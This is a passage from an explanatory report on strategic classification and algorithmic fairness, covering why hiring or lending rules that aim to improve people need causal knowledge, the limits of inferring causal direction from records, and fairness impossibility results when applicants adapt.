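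An employer that gives applicants the easier advice and promises to honour it commits itself to hiring people it knows to be unqualified. Without that promise, applicants may follow the advice and still be rejected because the employer has since retrained its decision rule.

The 2025 paper by König, Fokkema and colleagues measures how often that second outcome would occur. They used five artificial settings and one based on real college admissions data, to which they fitted a linear causal model of first-year grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect of the outcome, and the effect was easier to change. After rejected applicants had followed the advice, the researchers retrained the rule on data in which these applicants made up a third. In the college setting, the acceptance rate among them then fell by about 80 percentage points for both kinds of acceptance-focused advice. The drop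 was between 85 and 98 points in four of the artificial settings but only 1 to 16 points in the fifth, so advice to change a non-causal feature does not always fail this badly. With improvement-focused advice, the acceptance rate did not fall in any of the six settings. However, the researchers gave the improvement-focused method the correct causal model, which a real college would not have.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) follows the process over many rounds of advice and retraining. It uses two lending datasets. One is artificial, with seven features including education, income and savings, and the other contains the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, condensed into six features. In the paper's model, changing one feature on advice also changes the features that depend on it. Even when savings could not be changed directly,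 they changed substantially because they depend on income.

A parameter κ sets how strongly people act on the advice, and the researchers averaged their results over 20 random variations in costs. On the Taiwanese data, retraining converged within a few rounds at every κ they tried. On the artificial data, it converged for small values but not when κ was 5, 10 or 15. Their theorem guarantees convergence only when κ is below about 0.00000001, so it does little to predict when retraining will fail to converge. They also compared an ordinary predictor, trained as if nobody would react, with a stable one and a nearly optimal one. As κ grew, the ordinary predictor did progressively worse than the other two, which stayed close to each other.

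Avasarala and colleagues conclude that accounting for causal responses reduces the incentive to game, but their experiments show only the value of anticipating people's reactions. The ordinary predictor in the comparison ignores reactions altogether, and the experiments do not compare causal advice with advice that ignores causes. They also score the predictors by prediction error, not by repayment. In the Taiwanese data, the "outcome" is itself a probability that a logistic regression computes from the six features, so the experiment has no separate record of whether a client who followed the advice became more likely to repay. The two studies led by König are better evidence that the causal content of advice matters, although they too rely on simulated responses.

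### When prediction is enough

Many decisions need no causal model of the outcome. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because an umbrella has no effect on the weather. But someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

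They express the difference in one equation. If a decision-maker's payoff π depends on her decision d and an outcome Y, then a small change in the decision alters the payoff by

dπ/dd = ∂π/∂d + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂d)

The first term is the direct value of the decision, which depends on what Y will be, so estimating it is a prediction problem. The second term contains ∂Y/∂d, the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating that effect is a causal problem. The second term is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains, but it is the only reason to do the rain dance.

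Their main application is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and its benefits take months to appear, so a patient who will soon die of something else gains little from it. A doctor who could predict such deaths could spare those patients the surgery. The researchers predicted deaths between one and twelve months after the operation. They left out the first month because the operation itself might cause those deaths, which keeps the problem close to the umbrella case, where the decision does not change the outcome being predicted.

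In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, the same condition is a constant distribution map, meaning that every rule leads to the same population. The stable rule, the optimal rule and the ordinary best predictor are then identical. A company nearly meets this condition if it uses an unannounced score once, to choose among people who have already applied. The predictor 0.5x works equally well for the company in the practice world and the signal world, because the company is trying to find skilled people, not to increase anyone's skill. Requiring a causal model here would take more work and might reduce accuracy, since non-causal features such as test results are often very informative.

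The condition can fail in two ways. People may adapt before the decision, as applicants do when they know the rule, or the decision may affect them, as a high interest rate affects a borrower. Some decisions also combine a prediction problem with a causal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate, which is a prediction problem, and then choose help for them, which is a causal one. If the help works, students the model predicted would drop out will graduate, and a district that judged the model by its accuracy would count each of them as a mistake.

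### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this limit decades earlier. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments compared policies using large statistical models fitted to past data. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the relationships in these models partly reflected how households and firms behaved under the policies of the time. A new policy would give them reason to behave differently, which would change the estimated relationships.

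The best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government cannot use this pattern to raise employment permanently by accepting higher inflation. Once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas accepted that models based on such patterns could forecast well in the short term, but argued that this is no evidence that they can compare policies.

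Retraining does not solve this problem, because fresh data describe the population under the current rule. Even a company whose rule is stable under retraining does not know what would happen if it doubled the points for contributions or stopped counting them, unless it has tried this or has a model of how people would respond. The problem matters more when people respond strongly. If they barely respond, old data still predict outcomes well under a new rule, but the rule also cannot do much to improve people.

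Lucas proposed modelling the preferences and constraints behind people's choices, which should stay the same when policy changes. In the hiring example, these are the value of a job offer and the effort of making contributions, so they belong to the agent model. They would let the company predict how many contributions people make under a new rule, but not how those contributions affect skill. Miller and colleagues prove that any method that reliably finds rules that lead people to improve must contain causal knowledge of how actions affect outcomes such as skill.

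## Must any method that improves people solve a causal problem?

Suppose a company has complete records of past applicants, knows what every change would cost them, and wants a hiring rule that makes people better engineers. Miller and colleagues call this the *good incentives problem*. A method for solving it receives two inputs:

- the joint distribution of features and outcome before anyone adapts, and
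- the agents' cost function.

It must return a rule with positive improvement, I(f) > 0. If no such rule exists, it must return "Fail".

This version of the company's task is easier in some ways. Any improvement is enough, however small, whereas Haghtalab and colleagues look for the rule that improves people most. The method is also given the exact distribution, so there is no sampling error, but it is not given the causal graph.

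Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with a method that always answers correctly could use it to find the direction of every arrow in that graph. They start from the graph's *skeleton*, which has a line between each cause and its direct effect but no arrowheads. Running the method once for each line restores all the arrowheads. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a *reduction* because it turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

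### Reading an arrow from "Fail"

Take two linked variables, Xi and Xj, and suppose we want to know which causes the other. The proof builds an artificial instance of the good incentives problem:

1. Treat Xj as the outcome and every other variable as a feature, whatever the company actually cares about.
2. Add a copy of Xi to the features, to preserve each agent's original value.
3. Let agents change Xi for free, and make any other change cost more than the best possible score is worth.
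4. Run the method. If it returns a rule, draw Xi → Xj. If it returns "Fail", draw Xj → Xi.

Miller and colleagues set the prohibitive cost in step 3 to 2B, where B is the largest absolute value that any variable can take. They assume that the variables are bounded, so B is finite, and that no score can exceed B. An agent who changed any feature other than Xi would have a net loss, so even a careless agent leaves the other features alone.

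If Xj causes Xi, changing Xi has no direct or indirect effect on Xj, because any path from Xi back to Xj would close a loop, and the theorem covers only graphs without loops. Every rule therefore produces zero improvement, and "Fail" is the only correct answer.

Suppose Xi causes Xj, and assume for now that some way of changing Xi raises the average of Xj. The best new value of Xi may differ between agents, so let h(x) be the best value for an agent whose original features are x. A decision rule could give one point only to agents whose Xi equals their h(x). Moving to that value takes no effort and is the only way to earn the point, so every agent does it and the average of Xj rises. Since an improving rule exists, the method must return one, though not necessarily this one, instead of "Fail".

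The copy matters when h(x) depends on an agent's starting features. For example, a company can't apply the rule "make two more contributions than you had" if it knows only the current number. In the agent model, an action changes only the features an agent acts on, so the copy still records her starting values.

Here is the proof at work on two variables. Suppose 100 applicants either contribute to open-source projects or don't, and are either skilled or not:

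| | Skilled | Not skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes | 40 | 10 |
| Does not contribute | 10 | 40 |

In a practice world, half of the applicants happen to contribute, and 80% of contributors become skilled, compared with 20% of the rest. In a signal world, half are skilled to begin with, and 80% of skilled applicants contribute, compared with 20% of the rest. Both worlds produce this table.

We make skill the outcome. Starting or stopping contributing doesn't change an applicant's payoff, but altering the copy lowers it by 2. In the practice world, a rule that gives one point for contributing leads everybody to contribute, and the share of skilled applicants rises from 50% to 80%. In the signal world, the share stays at 50% under every rule. A correct method must therefore return a rule in the practice world and "Fail" in the signal world.

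But the method receives the same distribution and costs in both worlds, so no method that relies on these inputs alone can be right in both. Choosing at random doesn't help. A method that returns an improving rule with probability p is right with probability p in the practice world and at most 1 − p in the signal world, so in one of them it is right at most half the time. A method that always answers correctly must have some other source of causal information.

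In the practice and signal worlds, the company could do without the answer "Fail" and simply reward contributions, which raises skill in the practice world and leaves it unchanged in the signal world. With a third variable, rewarding contributions can lower skill. Suppose again that open-source work takes time away from harder work, so that skill equals twice an applicant's experience, minus her contributions, plus noise. Suppose also that each extra unit of contributions goes with one extra unit of experience, on average. If contributions lead to jobs, and so to experience, one more unit of contributions raises skill by 2 − 1 = 1. If experienced people simply contribute more, one more unit lowers skill by 1. With normally distributed noise, both cases can produce the same records, so the company would not know whether to reward contributions or penalise them.

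### Causes that cannot raise the average

The proof relied on Miller and colleagues' Assumption 4.1, which says that for every arrow V → W, some way of setting V, possibly different for people with different features, must raise the average of W. Without this assumption, "Fail" could also mean that Xi causes Xj in a way that no rule can exploit, in which case we would draw the arrow backwards.

Their counterexample is Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and averages zero. Suppose ε is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Someone with X = 2 then has an outcome of 2 or −2, and someone with X = 5 has 5 or −5. X affects Y, but the average of Y is zero whatever people do. The problem comes partly from measuring improvement by an average. If the company cared about the share of people with an outcome above 3, moving everyone from X = 2 to X = 5 would raise that share from zero to a half.

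Miller and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in a large class of *additive noise models*, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. With two variables, the model is Y = g(X) + U, where U is the noise. If g is not constant, some value of X gives a higher g than people have on average, and moving everyone to that value raises the average of Y. With more variables, we can recover the noise terms of W's other ancestors by subtraction, and these determine the best value of V for each person.

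The proof also needs the distribution to be *faithful* to the graph, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of such cancelling that fits the hiring case. Suppose practice raises skill, which raises test results, but also tires people, which lowers their results by the same amount. Practice is then a cause of test results, but changing how much people practise would not change them. The method would correctly return "Fail", and we would wrongly conclude that test results cause practice.

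### Costs that rise with the true outcome

Miller and colleagues prove a parallel result about cost functions. Several papers on strategic classification, including the one by Milli, Miller and colleagues on social cost, assume that people pay more for changes that improve them more and nothing for changes that don't. Miller and colleagues call such costs *outcome-monotonic* and define them by two conditions:

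- An action is free exactly when it does not raise the agent's expected outcome.
- One action costs at least as much as another exactly when it leads to at least as high an expected outcome.

Read literally, the conditions conflict when two actions lower the outcome by different amounts, because the first condition makes both actions free while the second requires one to cost more than the other. The second condition makes sense only for actions that improve the outcome. This error doesn't affect the proofs, which use only the first condition.

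Proposition 5.1 states that anyone who could always construct such a cost function from the joint distribution could also orient the skeleton, using one cost function per line. For a line between Xi and Xj, the outcome is Xj and agents can change only Xi. If Xj causes Xi, no action helps, so every action has zero cost. If Xi causes Xj, Assumption 4.1 guarantees that some action helps somebody, so at least one action has a positive cost. In the example of the 100 applicants, starting to contribute must have a positive cost in the practice world, where it raises a person's chance of being skilled from 20% to 80%, and zero cost in the signal world.

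Sometimes a single cost function reveals much of the causal graph. In Miller and colleagues' Example 5.1, the outcome is a weighted sum of n causal features plus noise, and there are also m non-causal features. For one person, we look up the cost of raising each feature by one unit and the cost of lowering it by one unit. A feature has a positive weight if raising it has a cost, has a negative weight if lowering it has a cost, and is non-causal if both costs are zero. With ten features, 20 costs are enough to classify them all.

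This result is best read as a warning to people who build models. According to Miller and colleagues, some papers base the cost on Pr(y | x), the share of people with features x who have a good outcome. A company can calculate that share from its records, but the resulting costs would be the same in the practice and signal worlds, and outcome-monotonic only in the practice world. Measuring how much effort applicants really make would not guarantee outcome-monotonic costs either, because real costs often lack that property. For example, polishing a résumé takes an evening and makes nobody a better engineer.

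### How far the theorem reaches

The only barriers to improving people that Miller and colleagues find are the familiar limits on learning causes from data, and a company that already knows the causes doesn't face them. They describe their results as "not hardness results per se", and they don't prove that improving people is impossible or takes an impractical amount of computation.

The reduction also runs in only one direction. A method for finding improving rules can be used to find the arrows, but knowing the arrows may not be enough to find an improving rule, let alone to predict how much anyone will improve. Improvement is defined by counterfactuals about individuals, and models with the same arrows can disagree about these. Peters and colleagues construct two such models, which also have the same data and the same results in every possible experiment. In both, two variables that can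 be 0 or 1 cause a third that can be 0, 1 or 2. For a person whose three values are 1, 0 and 0, one model implies that the third value would still have been 0 if the first had been 0, and the other implies that it would have been 2.

The theorem covers methods that are right on every instance, so one successful rule is not evidence of causal knowledge. A company could reward open-source work on a hunch and get lucky. Góis and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that incentivising improvement "requires learning causal features". In the coding-test example, a rule that scored only a non-causal feature raised skill, and a company could have chosen that rule without learning anything about causes.

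A practical method also doesn't have to work on the instances used in the proof. A hiring consultant will never meet applicants who can change one feature without effort but would find every other feature prohibitively hard to change. The proof also treats each variable in turn as the outcome, but she will never have to raise test results for their own sake. Her method could fail on such instances and still be reliable on real ones, and the theorem would then not apply to it.

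However, the central difficulty also arises with an ordinary quadratic cost, as the two-worlds example showed. The artificial costs isolate one line of the skeleton at a time, which lets Miller and colleagues extend the argument from a single ambiguous case to the whole graph.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem of the same form about decision-making in general. They consider an agent that makes good decisions after any of a large set of changes to its environment, and show how to reconstruct a causal model of that environment from its decisions. Their result tolerates some error. If the agent performs slightly below the best possible, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong, and for small shortfalls its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Miller and colleagues' theorem has no such tolerance, so one wrong answer reverses an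 arrow. Richens and Everitt also need to exclude cases much like Y = εX, where a variable changes only the spread of another, but they prove that such cases are vanishingly rare among the models they consider. Their theorem can't replace Miller and colleagues' here because it covers only tasks in which the decision does not influence the environment, and a hiring rule that people adapt to does influence it.

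### Can past records reveal the direction?

The need to solve a causal problem would be much less of an obstacle if a company could find the direction of a causal arrow from its records. Peters and colleagues explain that this is impossible without restrictions on the equations, because any distribution fits many different graphs. If the noise is additive, the direction can usually be identified from the data.

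Suppose contributions X and a noise term V are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and skill is Y = X + V. At every level of contributions, skill is spread over a range of width 2. But applicants with a skill of 0 have contributions anywhere between −1 and 1, while those with a skill of 1.8 all have contributions between 0.8 and 1. An equation that computed X from Y would therefore need noise whose spread depended on Y. A company that was confident of a linear relation with independent noise could rule out that equation and conclude that contributions cause skill.

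With normal distributions, the data no longer show which variable is the cause. Peters and colleagues report that a linear relation with independent noise can be reversed only if the cause and the noise are both normal. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) explains that in the normal case the covariances contain everything the data can reveal, and both causal directions fit them equally well.

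Most nonlinear relations with additive noise also reveal which variable is the cause. For a given function and noise distribution, and under mild conditions, the distributions of the cause that would allow a reversal all lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of continuous distributions has infinitely many dimensions. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) also describes the exceptions as negligible. This somewhat weakens Miller and colleagues' argument, because they prove Assumption 4.1 in a class of models where records alone usually determine the direction. A method could often orient the arrows in these models with no outside causal information except the form of the equations.

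That form is a strong assumption. The direction is also identifiable if every equation has normal noise with the same variance, an assumption Peters and colleagues discuss. But the report's first pair of models shows that the result can then depend on the units. The signal model had noise variances of 8 and 8, and the practice model had 16 and 4, so a company that assumed equal variances would choose the signal model. If it counted contributions in pairs, the variances would become 8 and 2 in the signal model and 4 and 4 in the practice model, and the company would choose the practice model instead. Peters and colleagues warn that rescaling often makes this assumption unsuitable.

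Additive noise is a less arbitrary assumption, but it can also mislead. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that assuming the wrong class of equations can change the inferred causal direction, and *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) adds that such errors are often unavoidable in practice. Peters and colleagues also assume no feedback loops and no hidden common causes. Both assumptions are doubtful in hiring, where enthusiasm may increase both contributions and skill, and skilled people may contribute more and so learn more.

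Researchers have tested these methods on the Tübingen collection of real cause-and-effect pairs. *Identification of Bivariate Causal Directionality Based on Anticipated Asymmetric Geometries* (2026) cites an accuracy of 63%, give or take 10 points, for additive noise methods, and about 82% for two newer ones. Guessing would be right half the time. If each arrow had an 82% chance of being right and errors were independent, a company orienting ten arrows would get them all right only about 14% of the time. The company's task is also harder than these tests, because in every test pair one variable is already known to cause the other. Records can therefore give a company a useful hint about direction, but hardly enough to base a hiring policy on. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) states that, in general, telling the two directions apart for a pair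 of variables requires either interventions or additional assumptions.

### Was earlier work causal modelling in disguise?

Miller and colleagues conclude that much earlier work on strategic classification was implicitly causal modelling. One of their main examples is Kleinberg and Raghavan's work on when a grading scheme can lead a student to study. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. An *effort graph* gives the effect of each activity on each score. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points each to the test and homework scores, an hour of cheating adds three to the test score, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework score.

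To replace the gains from one hour of studying, the student would need two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying. That is more than an hour in total, so the teacher can make studying worthwhile by giving both scores enough weight. If scores rise in proportion to effort, the test must count for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade. Outside that range, an hour of cheating or copying raises the grade more than an hour of studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some scheme that rewards higher scores can produce the desired mix of effort, a simple weighted sum of the scores can too.

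An effort graph is a causal model, though it isn't called one. One of its important stated assumptions is that the evaluator knows how effort affects scores. A less visible causal claim is that studying makes students better and cheating doesn't, which enters the model as the teacher's preference. That claim is uncontroversial in a classroom, but in the hiring example the company doesn't know whether open-source work is more like studying or more like cheating.

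Haghtalab and colleagues assume that an agent's quality is a known function of her features, only some of which the decision-maker can see. If the function is linear, the best linear rule gives the visible features the same relative weights as they have in that function, ignores the other features, and makes the weights as large as allowed. For example, if three features matter equally and two are visible, the rule should reward those two equally. Each unit of change then produces about 82% of the improvement it would if all three were visible.

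Finding this rule requires no data about people. Pass-or-fail rules require data because only people near the threshold respond, but Haghtalab and colleagues use the samples only to learn what features people start with. All the causal knowledge is in the quality function. They acknowledge in their discussion that they assumed this function was known and that in many settings it might not be. A company that estimated it from records would again be unable to tell the two worlds apart.

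More recently, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, learn the quality function from data but keep the causal assumption. They assume that the same fixed function determines who is qualified before and after people change their features. Suppose applicants with a test score of at least 70 are qualified, everyone can gain up to five points, and the company sets its threshold at 72 because it has misjudged the true one. Anyone who starts at 67 or above can reach 72 and, by assumption, is then qualified, so the company still makes no mistakes. But if raising a test score doesn't raise the skill it reflects, applicants who started between 67 and 70 will also pass, and all of them will be unqualified. Attias and colleagues say that they study cases where the improvement is real, and their zero-error result depends on this assumption.

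None of these methods solves the good incentives problem, because each starts with causal knowledge that the problem does not provide. Miller and colleagues are right that the methods contain this knowledge, but their theorem does not show that earlier researchers had found a way to extract it from data. Those researchers had assumed it, in most cases openly. Anyone who wants to use these methods therefore has to get the causal knowledge from somewhere else, and more records of the same kind may not supply it. Attias and colleagues mention trying out different rules as one alternative, which Shavit and colleagues explored in 2020.

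One must also know the size of each effect, not only the direction of the arrows. If an hour of cheating or copying added five points instead of three, the student could replace an hour of studying with a total of 48 minutes of cheating and copying. The effort graph would have the same arrows, but no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could get the student to study.

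## What must be known to give two groups the same distribution of outcomes?

To make applicants more skilled, a company has to find a rule that raises average skill, if only slightly. Suppose it also wants to close a gap between two groups of applicants, A (for "advantaged") and D (for "disadvantaged"). The share of people who are skilled, called the group's *base rate*, is higher in group A. The company could leave the base rates as they are and treat both groups alike. Most research on algorithmic fairness has taken this approach, which soon led to a contradiction.

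### Three meanings of equal treatment

Somerstep and colleagues sort the usual fairness constraints into three types. They are easiest to state for a company that hires or rejects people who are either skilled or not:

- *Demographic parity*: the company hires the same share of each group.
- *Separation*: the company hires the same share of skilled applicants in each group (the *true positive rate*) and the same share of unskilled applicants (the *false positive rate*).
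- *Sufficiency*: the same share of each group's hires are skilled (the *predictive value* of being hired), and so are the same share of each group's rejected applicants.

Many researchers enforce only the first half of separation, an equal true positive rate, which they call *equality of opportunity*.

The criteria came into public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk, which violates separation. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating had the same predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended,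 and she proved that with unequal base rates an imperfect score cannot have equal predictive values and equal error rates. Her proof rests on an equation that holds within any group with base rate p:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − predictive value)/(predictive value) × true positive rate

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the hiring case, suppose the company's rule has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, each with 100 applicants:

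| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group D (base rate 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicants hired | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Unskilled applicants hired | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
| Total hired | 50 | 38 |
| Predictive value of being hired | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Separation holds, but demographic parity and sufficiency fail. The company could raise the predictive value in group D to 0.80 by hiring only six of its unskilled applicants. Unskilled applicants from group A would then be more than twice as likely to get a job as those from group D, so separation would fail instead.

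Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They ask for *calibration* in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are in fact skilled. They also ask that skilled people have the same average score in both groups, and that unskilled people do too. A short calculation shows the conflict. Let s₁ be the average score of skilled people and s₀ that of unskilled people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p, which rearranges to

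s₀/(1 − s₁) = p/(1 − p)

If s₀ and s₁ are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

Somerstep and colleagues state the theorem for any two of demographic parity, separation and sufficiency. That is slightly too broad, because a company that hired by lottery would satisfy both demographic parity and separation whatever the base rates. But a lottery would not satisfy sufficiency, and it would not help the company find skilled people.

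### Equal base rates remove the conflict

If half of group D were skilled, the rule in the table would hire 40 skilled and 10 unskilled applicants from each group, and all three criteria would hold. This exception is of little use when the population is fixed, because the company can't control how many applicants are skilled. Somerstep and colleagues point out that it has some control when applicants adapt. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) likewise uses incentives to move groups to a state where the criteria no longer conflict.

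Somerstep and colleagues therefore apply the criteria ex post, to the population that exists once people have adapted, and define two goals:

- *Equality of responses*: the average outcome E[Y′] is the same in every group.
- *Equality of treatment*: selection rates, false positive and false negative rates, and the predictive values of both acceptance and rejection are the same in every group.

By their Proposition 2.6, a rule achieves both goals exactly when the joint distribution of outcome and decision is the same in every group. With yes-or-no outcomes and decisions, a group has only four kinds of people: skilled and hired, skilled and rejected, unskilled and hired, and unskilled and rejected. Three numbers determine all four shares: the share who are skilled, the share the company hires, and the share who are both skilled and hired.

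Equality of treatment implies equality of responses when the company hires some people from each group and rejects others. Suppose it hires half of each group, and in each group 80% of those hired and 20% of those rejected are skilled. Then the base rate, the share of people who are skilled, must be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 in both groups. The converse does not hold, because two groups can have the same base rate while the company sets a higher bar for one of them.

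Meeting fairness criteria on old data does not give two groups the same distribution of outcomes. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, cite a proof by Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso that a predictor which satisfies separation or sufficiency at training will violate that criterion after deployment, because decisions change once people act on the predictions, and outcomes change with them.

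### By how much must each group improve?

Miller and colleagues defined improvement for a whole population, but the definition also works for each group separately. Let I_A(f) and I_D(f) be the average improvement that a rule f brings about in groups A and D. The gap after adaptation is then

E[Y′ | A] − E[Y′ | D] = (E[Y | A] − E[Y | D]) + I_A(f) − I_D(f)

The final gap is zero only if I_D(f) − I_A(f) equals the initial gap. A rule that improves both groups equally leaves the gap unchanged, and one that improves them unequally can widen it. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) measures long-term fairness by the difference between groups in average expected gain in qualification, so a value of zero leaves any initial gap in place.

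Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group D are skilled. For an applicant, the effort of making *a* extra units of open-source contributions is as burdensome as losing c·a²/2 points of score. If the company awards θ points per unit, she makes θ/c extra units. Each unit raises her chance of being skilled by β, so her group's base rate rises by βθ/c.

The company believes that c = 1 and β = 0.1 in both groups. It awards one point per unit in group A and three in group D, expecting the base rates to rise by 10 and 30 percentage points. (It uses different awards because, in their basic labour-market model, Somerstep and colleagues prove that a rule that ignores group membership cannot equalise outcomes.) The result depends on whether the company's beliefs are correct:

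| What is true | Extra units (A, D) | Base rates afterwards (A, D) | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is right | 1, 3 | 70%, 70% | 0 |
| β is 0.05 in both groups | 1, 3 | 65%, 55% | 10 |
| β is 0.15 in both groups | 1, 3 | 75%, 85% | −10 |
| β is 0 in both groups | 1, 3 | 60%, 40% | 20 |
| β is 0.05 in group D only | 1, 3 | 70%, 55% | 15 |
| c is 2 in group D | 1, 1.5 | 70%, 55% | 15 |

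Any positive β would raise skill in both groups, but only one value closes the gap between them. The company's rule brings the groups within two percentage points of equality only if the true β is between 0.09 and 0.11. Records from before the rule may not be enough to determine β, since they could be identical for every row of the table.

The last two rows leave the same gap for different reasons. If group D's costs are higher than the company thought, its applicants make fewer contributions than expected, and the company can see this. If contributions have a smaller effect on skill than the company thought, applicants still behave as predicted, so only measuring skill would reveal the mistake. Either mistake also brings back the conflict between fairness criteria. With base rates of 70% and 55%, a rule with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups has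 a predictive value of 0.90 in group A and 0.83 in group D.

Closing the gap can require much more effort from one group than from the other. Even when the company is right, each applicant in group D makes an effort equivalent to 4.5 points, compared with 0.5 in group A. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reviews definitions of fairness that compare how much effort different groups need for the same result. By these definitions, a rule that equalises outcomes may still be unfair.

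If skill is a matter of degree, two groups can have the same average skill but different distributions. A fixed award per unit leads everyone in a group to make the same number of extra contributions. Under the practice model, this adds the same amount to everyone's skill, so it can make the two averages equal but does not change any difference in spread. To equalise the whole distribution, the company would need a rule whose effect varies with skill, and would have to know its effect at each skill level.

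Sometimes no rule of the kind the company uses can close the gap. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, study people who face the same kind of decision again and again, and whose chance of being qualified next time depends on their group, their present qualification and the latest decision. As an invented example, suppose people move between the two states with these probabilities:

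| | Group A, if rejected | Group A, if accepted | Group D, if rejected | Group D, if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified people who become qualified | 40% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Qualified people who stay qualified | 70% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

If the company rejected everyone in group A, the group's base rate would settle at 57%, and if it accepted everyone, at 86%. For group D, the figures are 20% and 50%. The two ranges do not overlap, so by Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 2 no threshold rule can bring the groups to the same base rate, even with a separate threshold for each. They suggest changing the probabilities themselves, for example by supporting people after a decision. But a company has to know these probabilities to find out whether the ranges overlap.

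### Can a method for closing gaps reveal causes?

Somerstep and colleagues call their aim "closely related" to leading people to improve, but they don't prove a counterpart to Miller and colleagues' theorem about causal arrows. Their algorithm starts with a correct model of how each group will respond. They say that knowing a policy's long-term effects is "necessary", and that this requirement is a limitation of their approach.

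The counterpart sketched here is this report's own derivation, not a published theorem. A method receives, for each of two groups, the joint distribution of features and outcome before anyone adapts, and the group's cost function. It must return a rule that makes the groups' average outcomes equal, or "Fail" if no such rule exists. The rule may treat the groups differently.

Take two linked variables, Xi and Xj, and suppose we want to know which causes the other:

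1. Treat Xj as the outcome. Let group D be the original population, and let its members change Xi for free but make every other change prohibitively costly. As in the original proof, include a copy of each person's starting Xi among the features.
2. Give everyone a lottery ticket, a random number between 0 and 1 that nobody can change, and include it among the features.
3. Invent a group A whose average outcome is higher by an amount δ and whose members cannot afford to change anything.
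4. Run the method. If it returns a rule, draw Xi → Xj. If it returns "Fail", draw Xj → Xi.

If Xj causes Xi, changing Xi does not affect Xj. Each group's average Xj therefore stays the same, the gap between the two averages remains δ, and "Fail" is the only correct answer.

If Xi causes Xj, then under Miller and colleagues' Assumption 4.1, some way of changing Xi raises group D's average by an amount M. If M is at least δ, a suitable rule rewards people whose tickets are below δ/M for making that change, and rewards everyone else for staying as they are. The average then rises by exactly δ, so the method must return a rule.

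The argument applies to the earlier example of 100 applicants, half of whom are skilled. In the practice world, leading everyone to contribute raises the skilled share from 50% to 80%, so M is 30 percentage points. If 70% of the invented group is skilled, δ is 20 points. A rule that leads a random two-thirds of applicants to contribute, and leaves the rest as they are, brings the skilled share to the same 70%. In the signal world the correct answer is "Fail", so again no method using only these inputs can be right in both worlds.

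This argument needs a stronger assumption than the original. Miller and colleagues require only that each cause can raise the average of its effect by some amount, however small. To orient a line with one run, we also need to know a positive δ that is no larger than any of these amounts, because otherwise "Fail" could mean that Xi's effect is too weak to close the gap. We could avoid this assumption by testing both directions with smaller and smaller values of δ until one direction produced a rule, but we would not know in advance how many runs that would take.

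The limits of the original theorem apply here too. In particular, the argument establishes only the direction of each causal arrow, but closing a real gap between groups depends on the sizes of the effects.

### Levelling down, and trial and error

A company can sometimes equalise outcomes without knowing these sizes in advance, for example by making the better-off group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term *levelling down* for fairness methods that reduce a predictor's performance for one group solely to narrow a disparity. A company can level down outcomes too. Lowering group A's base rate from 60% to exactly 40% would take as much causal knowledge as raising group D's to 60%, but driving both rates to zero may take much less.

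In a 1993 model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, which Somerstep and colleagues also analyse, workers become qualified only if doing so raises their chance of being hired enough to justify the cost. If a firm hires nobody and qualifying is always costly, no one in either group qualifies, so outcomes are equal. The firm does not need to know how costs differ between the groups, but it still relies on the causal assumption that people qualify only to get the job. Outcomes can also be equalised with an incentive strong enough for everyone to qualify, and beyond that point its exact strength doesn't matter.

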